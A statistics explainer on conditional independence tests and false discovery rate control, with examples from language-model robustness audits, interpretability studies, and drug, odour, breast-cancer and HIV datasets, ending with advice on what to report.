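A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a difference between two answers is weak evidence that changing the prompt had an effect. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) samples k answers to the original prompt and k to the changed one. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector. The test statistic compares the similarities among the original answers with those between the two sets, and shuffling the 2k answers between the sets gives a p-value. The test misses changes in wording that the embedding does not capture.

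Rauba and colleagues put instructions such as "Act as a doctor" before a medical question and tested nine models. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the eight tests with medical roles was significant at the 5% level, while five of the eight with roles such as comedian or child were. They conclude that smaller models respond less sensibly. Gemma-2-9B fits this conclusion, since its answers changed for three of the four medical roles and none of the others. But Llama-3.1-8B's answers changed for none of the medical roles and three of the other four, a pattern similar to that of the GPT models. Without a correction for multiple testing, 18 of the 72 tests were significant, and up to about four would be expected by chance. Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the significance level by the number of tests, or using a less strict correction.

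An analyst can query a fixed model as often as the budget allows, so even trivial differences become statistically significant. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two nearly identical wordings. The model answered yes 87.0% of the time to one and 94.8% to the other. With 168,700 answers to each, the p-value was practically zero, and a few hundred answers to each would usually have been enough to reject the hypothesis that the two rates were equal. Similarly, the SHAP-XRT p-value falls to its minimum for any γ above zero if the statistic averages enough redraws.

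Acharyya and colleagues enlarge the null hypothesis to include harmless rewordings. The user lists wordings they consider equivalent, and the test estimates the probability that the model answers yes to each. The statistic is the smallest gap between the new prompt's probability and any of these. If the equivalent wordings give 0.87, 0.91 and 0.95, a new prompt with 0.90 has a gap of 0.01 and one with 0.60 has a gap of 0.27. The test rejects when the gap exceeds a cut-off, and its type I error approaches the stated level in large samples. Adding wordings lowers the power, because one of the noisy estimates is more likely to fall near the new prompt's.

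Other recent work borrows the selection rules. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies knockoffs to internal features of Pythia-70M, a small language model. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds and subtracts the same random noise from an image's internal representation and estimates false discoveries from the number of negative results, much as the OSFT does. The OSFT's symmetry comes from redrawing the feature, but adding and subtracting noise doesn't justify the same symmetry for a nonlinear model, and the paper calls it a working assumption.

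### Does the replacement distribution decide the answer?

To a large extent it does. The table gives one-sided p-values for X_1 under the model 0.2X_1 + 0.8X_2, with two choices of Q:

| Input | X_1 redrawn given x_2 | X_1 redrawn from its overall distribution |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 = 1.2, x_2 = 0 | 0.003 | 0.12 |
| x_1 = 1.8, x_2 = 2 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

At the 5% level, the two choices give different results for both inputs. The first choice compares x_1 with the values expected given x_2, and the second compares it with its values across the whole population.

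Even when the features are uncorrelated, the test cannot detect the model's reliance on X_1 if Q is exactly the conditional distribution of X_1 in the population that the inputs come from. The real value for a random input is then itself a draw from Q, so the p-value is at or below 0.05 for about 5% of inputs, however heavily the model relies on X_1. Every null hypothesis is true and every selection is a false discovery. A useful Q has to leave something out. In the simulations it left out the "interesting" values, and inpainting tends to leave out the object. In the text experiment, however, the second BERT model was meant to imitate real reviews, and if it had done so perfectly, every discovery would have been false.

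Burns and colleagues accept that importance is relative to Q and that the choice of Q depends on the application. They require replacements that resemble the training data, because models can behave strangely on other inputs. Users can also inspect the replacements, which is how Burns and colleagues traced the selection of empty sky to bad inpainting. They suggest filtering out unrealistic replacements with a separate model, but did not test this. For any Q, the IRT and the OSFT never select a feature that has no effect on the model's output, because they keep all other features fixed.

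An analyst can also try several replacement distributions. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares chosen sets of attention heads in a vision-language model with two kinds of random sets, one matched by layer and the other also matched by how much attention the heads paid to the image. In a test of whether the chosen heads were necessary, seven of eight sets beat all 20 random sets of both kinds. But with 20 random sets the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is not significant after correcting for the paper's 12 settings. The paper reran two settings with 250 random sets matched by layer. The chosen heads scored more than 17 standard deviations above the average random set, but the corrected p-value was 0.048, the lowest possible with 250 sets.

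## Interpreting and reporting the selected features

### A drug study and an odour study

PLX4720 blocks the abnormal protein that the BRAF V600E mutation produces, so a good analysis of the drug study should select that mutation. The HRT of Tansey and colleagues selected it (p at most 0.00001), but a simple ranking by coefficient would have too. The two methods disagree about the gene RNU6-104P, which ranked fourth by coefficient but had an HRT p-value of 0.997. A p-value so close to 1 means that the models predicted held-out cell lines at least as well with nearly every random redraw as with the gene's real values. The pattern that gave the gene its large coefficient in training therefore did not carry over to other cell lines.

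Of the 38 features that BH selected, twelve have p-values below 0.00005, and six have p-values between 0.005 and the cut-off of about 0.0087. If nearly all 873 features are null, we would expect about three null features between 0.005 and 0.0087, and almost none below 0.00005. So about half of those six may be false discoveries, even though the target false discovery rate for the whole list was 20%. A scientist who can run only a dozen follow-up experiments should therefore favour the features with the smallest p-values.

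The 873 features remained after two filters. Tansey and colleagues first dropped features whose absolute correlation with the drug response was below 0.1, then those with a coefficient below 0.001. The coefficient filter would be safe with a single split, but in the cross-validated version every cell line helps to train most of the models, so the average coefficient depends on all the rows. The cautious remedy is to count the discarded features in m, as in the screen for the distilled CRT. If the filters had started from 8,730 features, ten times as many, BH with this larger m would have kept about 18 of the 38 selected features, including BRAF V600E.

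In the odour study, volunteers had smelled hundreds of molecules and rated each one in 20 categories. Tansey and colleagues used a random forest to predict the average "bakery" rating from the molecules' chemical structure. They tested the 93 features with an importance score of at least 0.001, again at a target FDR of 20%. Some of the ten top-ranked features were:

| Rank by importance | Feature | Importance | p-value | Selected |
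|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Isovanillin | 0.2629 | 0.0012 | yes |
| 2 | Vanillin isobutyrate | 0.0528 | 0.2553 | no |
| 3 | Ethyl vanillin | 0.0481 | 0.0430 | no |
| 4 | Ethyl vanillin acetate | 0.0258 | 0.6066 | no |
| 9 | Ethyl isovalerate | 0.0123 | 0.7837 | no |

Isovanillin was the only one of the ten that BH selected. Ethyl vanillin, with a p-value of 0.043, would be significant in an ordinary test at the 5% level, but BH would select it only if about 20 of the 93 features had p-values that small.

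The six top-ranked features are all named after close chemical relatives of vanillin. They probably measure a molecule's similarity to the named compound, in which case they are strongly correlated. The large p-value for ethyl vanillin then means only that this feature adds little detectable information about whether a molecule smells like a bakery once isovanillin and the other features are known. Resembling ethyl vanillin may still be associated with that smell.

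### A breast cancer study with 100 runs

Li and Candès ran Selective SeqStep+ on the 164 breast cancer genes 100 times, because the resamples are random. Each test conditioned on the other genes' expression and on the number of copies of each gene. They modelled the expression levels as jointly Gaussian, and the statistic was the size of a coefficient in a penalized logistic regression. The table lists the genes that at least about 10% of the runs selected:

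| Share of runs that selected the gene | Genes |
|---|---|
| 95–99% | HRAS, RUNX1, FBXW7, GPS2, NRAS |
| 58–82% | FANCD2, MAP3K13, AHNAK, MAP2K4, CTNNA1 |
| 10–35% | NCOA3, LAMA2, GATA3 |

The shares add up to about nine genes per run, but the table has 13. The 10% target applies to the list from one run and is not guaranteed for the combined list. Li and Candès call their cut-off somewhat arbitrary and make no claims about the genes above it. The choice of statistic also affects which genes are selected, since the distilled CRT selected HRAS, RUNX1, FBXW7, GPS2 and MAP3K13 but not NRAS.

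A gene's selection frequency is not the probability that the gene matters. All 100 runs used the same patients, so a null gene that happened to be associated with stage in these patients would reappear in most runs. With nine resamples, the frequency mainly gives a rough indication of the gene's p-value. A gene whose p-value would be 0.001 with unlimited resamples scores higher than all nine of its random copies 99% of the time, and one with a p-value of 0.06 does so 57% of the time.

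Ramdas (2026), in *The stable false discovery rate*, combines runs in a way that keeps an error guarantee. Each run gives every feature it selects a weight of 1 divided by the length of its list. The analyst averages the weights over the runs and, if no list was empty, divides them by the largest average. Suppose one run selects four features and another selects 20. A feature on both lists gets 1, a feature on only the short list gets 0.83 and a feature on only the long list gets 0.17. The last two features have the same selection frequency, 0.5. The expected share of the total weight that goes to null features equals the average FDR of the runs, however strongly the runs depend on one another.

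Raw selection frequencies lack this guarantee. In Ramdas's example, there are ten relevant features with overwhelming evidence and 90 null features whose p-values are all equal. Each run selects either the ten or all 100, and it selects all 100 with probability 10%, so its FDR is 9%. If 12 of 120 runs select everything, each null feature has a frequency of 0.10, and the null features account for 47% of the summed frequencies. They account for only 9% of the total under Ramdas's weights.

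The same approach can cover choices other than the random seed. Ramdas ran 120 BH analyses of 7,129 gene measurements from 38 leukaemia patients, varying the treatment of weak measurements, the test statistic and the subset of patients. The analyses used ordinary two-group comparisons, not conditional tests. The lists ranged from 178 to 951 measurements, and only 66 were on every list. In a separate group of 34 patients, 51.3% of the measurements with a weight above 0.75 showed the same effect, compared with 5.5% of those with a positive weight of at most 0.25. The guarantee holds only if the analyst fixes the set of runs in advance, so it does not cover rerunning the analysis until the list looks right.

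### Features that the test leaves out

A feature can be missing from the list because it is null, or because the test had too little power to detect it. The second explanation is likely when the feature has a near-duplicate. For example, in the pair of features from Salem's tests, X_2 is X_1 plus 0.1 times standard normal noise. If Y is X_1 plus standard normal noise, only X_1 is relevant, but its variance given X_2 is about 0.0099.

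Even with the best possible model of the response, the HRT's power formula gives a distance of only √(0.0099n) standard deviations between the real statistic and the mean of its resamples. A one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when this distance is 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487, which takes about 2.487²/0.0099 ≈ 625 samples. With 100 samples, the power is about 26%. If X_1 were one of 500 features and the only discovery at q = 0.1, the test would need about 1,940 samples for 80% power. If nobody had measured X_2, about ten samples would be enough for 80% power at the 5% level.

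An analyst with 100 samples will therefore usually select neither feature, even though X_1 drives the response. Shaer and Romano describe this as an inherent limitation of conditional independence testing, and in their simulations the HRT lost power as the correlation among the features rose. A feature's result also depends on what else the scientists measured, since adding a near-copy to the data can remove a relevant feature from the list.

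The remedy is to test the near-duplicates as a group. The null hypothesis is then that the response is independent of X_1 and X_2 together, given all the other features. The analyst redraws both columns jointly from their distribution given the other features and computes the p-value as usual. The example has no other features, so conditioning does not reduce the group's variance, and a test with 100 samples would almost certainly reject the null hypothesis.

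Chen and colleagues recommend the same change for knockoffs when genetic variants are highly correlated. According to *A Powerful and Precise Feature-level Filter using Group Knockoffs* (2024), the gain arises partly because copies of a whole group can differ more from the originals than copies of single features can. In linear-model simulations, *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014) found that one group test had power close to 1 for whole blocks of correlated features at every correlation, but no power for a group of just the three relevant features.

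Rejecting a group means concluding that at least one of its features is relevant, without identifying which one. The FDR then applies to groups, so the analyst should not report every member as a discovery. The analyst should form the groups without using the response, for example by clustering the features on their correlations. *Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting with Correlated Variables* (2013) avoids choosing one group size by arranging the features of a linear model in a tree of clusters and testing from large clusters down to smaller ones. A strong feature that is not highly correlated with others can then be significant alone, while weak, highly correlated features may be significant only as a cluster.

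A feature may also be missing because a filter removed it before the test. The correlation filter in the drug study, for example, could discard a mutation that affects the response only in combination with another.

### A p-value is not an effect size

In the drug study, BH selected the NTSR1 mutation although 671 features had larger coefficients. A p-value depends on the sample size as well as the size of the effect. The next table compares two features that are uncorrelated with all others, in studies where the feature and the noise each have variance 1:

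| Coefficient | Samples | One-sided p-value | Share of the response's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100,000 | 0.0000000001 | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 0.003 | 20% |

The feature in the first row has by far the smaller p-value but is nearly useless for prediction. P-values also cannot rank features that all reach the smallest p-value possible with B resamples, as BRAF V600E and a mutation in HIP1 did in the drug study.

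One useful measure of a feature's importance is the average rise in held-out error when the analyst redraws the feature from its conditional distribution given the others. With squared error and the best possible model, half of this rise is the reduction in error from adding the feature to the others. Estimates tend to be too high if they use the same rows that were used to select the features, because features are selected partly by luck. Estimating importance on separate rows reduces this bias.

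### The FDR describes an average

With a target of 20%, the share of null features on a particular list can be higher or lower than 20%. In Ramdas's example, every run has an FDR of 9%, but nine lists in ten contain no null features and the tenth is 90% null.

Even with independent p-values, the number of null features selected varies. In the drug study, if nearly all 873 features were null, about seven null features would pass the cut-off of 0.0087 on average, and the actual number would usually be between three and 13. All these figures assume that the p-values are valid. When the conditional distribution is estimated, nobody knows the true error rate on real data, as Pan and colleagues emphasize.

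The false discovery rate target also does not apply to subsets of the list. A scientist who keeps only the mutations, or only the features that fit a favourite theory, may end up with a much higher proportion of null features.

### When a selected feature is a cause

Pan and colleagues give two conditions under which the relevant features are the causes of the response. There must be no hidden common causes, and the response must not cause any of the features. The second condition is certain to hold if the scientists measured every feature before the response.

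Hidden common causes are hard to rule out in cell line studies. In *Black Box FDR*, Tansey and colleagues selected the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 for the response to lapatinib, a breast cancer drug. Mutations in these genes are common in breast cancer, so the test may have detected the type of cancer rather than an effect of the genes. Adding the cancer type as a feature would remove this particular explanation. The selected genes' known links to breast cancer are weak evidence for the result, although Tansey and colleagues find them reassuring. The team had already narrowed the 66 features down to relevant mutations, and many other subsets would also have looked plausible.

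The breast cancer study of Li and Candès may fail the other condition. Its expression levels come from tumours that had already reached a certain stage, and a growing tumour can change the expression of its genes. Including consequences of the response among the features can even make an unrelated feature relevant. Suppose X and Y are independent, and a feature Z is X + Y plus a little noise. Y is much easier to predict from X and Z together than from Z alone, so a CRT will select X, although X has no effect on Y.

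A feature that causes the response can also be null. If one gene affects the response only by changing the expression of a second gene, and the data measure the second gene exactly, the first adds no information. So even when both conditions hold, the test finds only causes that are direct relative to the features in the data. Random assignment, as in the conjoint survey, gives a much firmer basis for causal claims.

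### What to report

Readers need the following details to judge a list of selected features or to reproduce it:

- The source of each conditional distribution. This is either the design of the experiment or a fitted model, with the rows used to fit it and its inputs, such as the principal components in the drug study.
- The test statistic, including the model, the loss, the data split and the tuning. The report should also confirm that the analyst chose them before seeing any p-values.
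- The number of resamples B. With 200 draws for each of the 66 lapatinib features, for example, BH at 10% could select no fewer than four genes if the p-values include the added 1.
- The target q, the multiple-testing rule and the number of hypotheses m that went into it.
- Any screening or grouping, with the rows it used and the number of features before and after. The report should state whether the discarded features counted towards m and whether the tests still conditioned on them.
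- The random seeds and the number of runs, which the analyst should fix in advance. If the lists differ, readers need the length of each list and the selection frequencies or Ramdas's weights.
- The result of a calibration check on the study's own features, at p-values as small as those that BH uses.
- The p-values and effect sizes of all tested features, including those that the procedure did not select.

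Shaer and Romano ran the calibration check before the real test in a study of resistance to the HIV drug lopinavir. Their data recorded the presence or absence of 150 mutations in 1,555 viruses. They sampled the mutations from a fitted Gaussian distribution, which cannot be correct for binary features. Because of this mismatch, they first kept the real mutations and simulated the response as half the cube of a weighted sum of some of them. Over 20 random splits, the FDR stayed below the 20% target. The check would be stronger if it covered several kinds of response instead of one.

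They repeated the real-data analysis on 1,000 random splits and reported the average number of selected mutations to compare ways of training the model. A virologist planning experiments would also need the name of each selected mutation and the share of splits in which it was selected.
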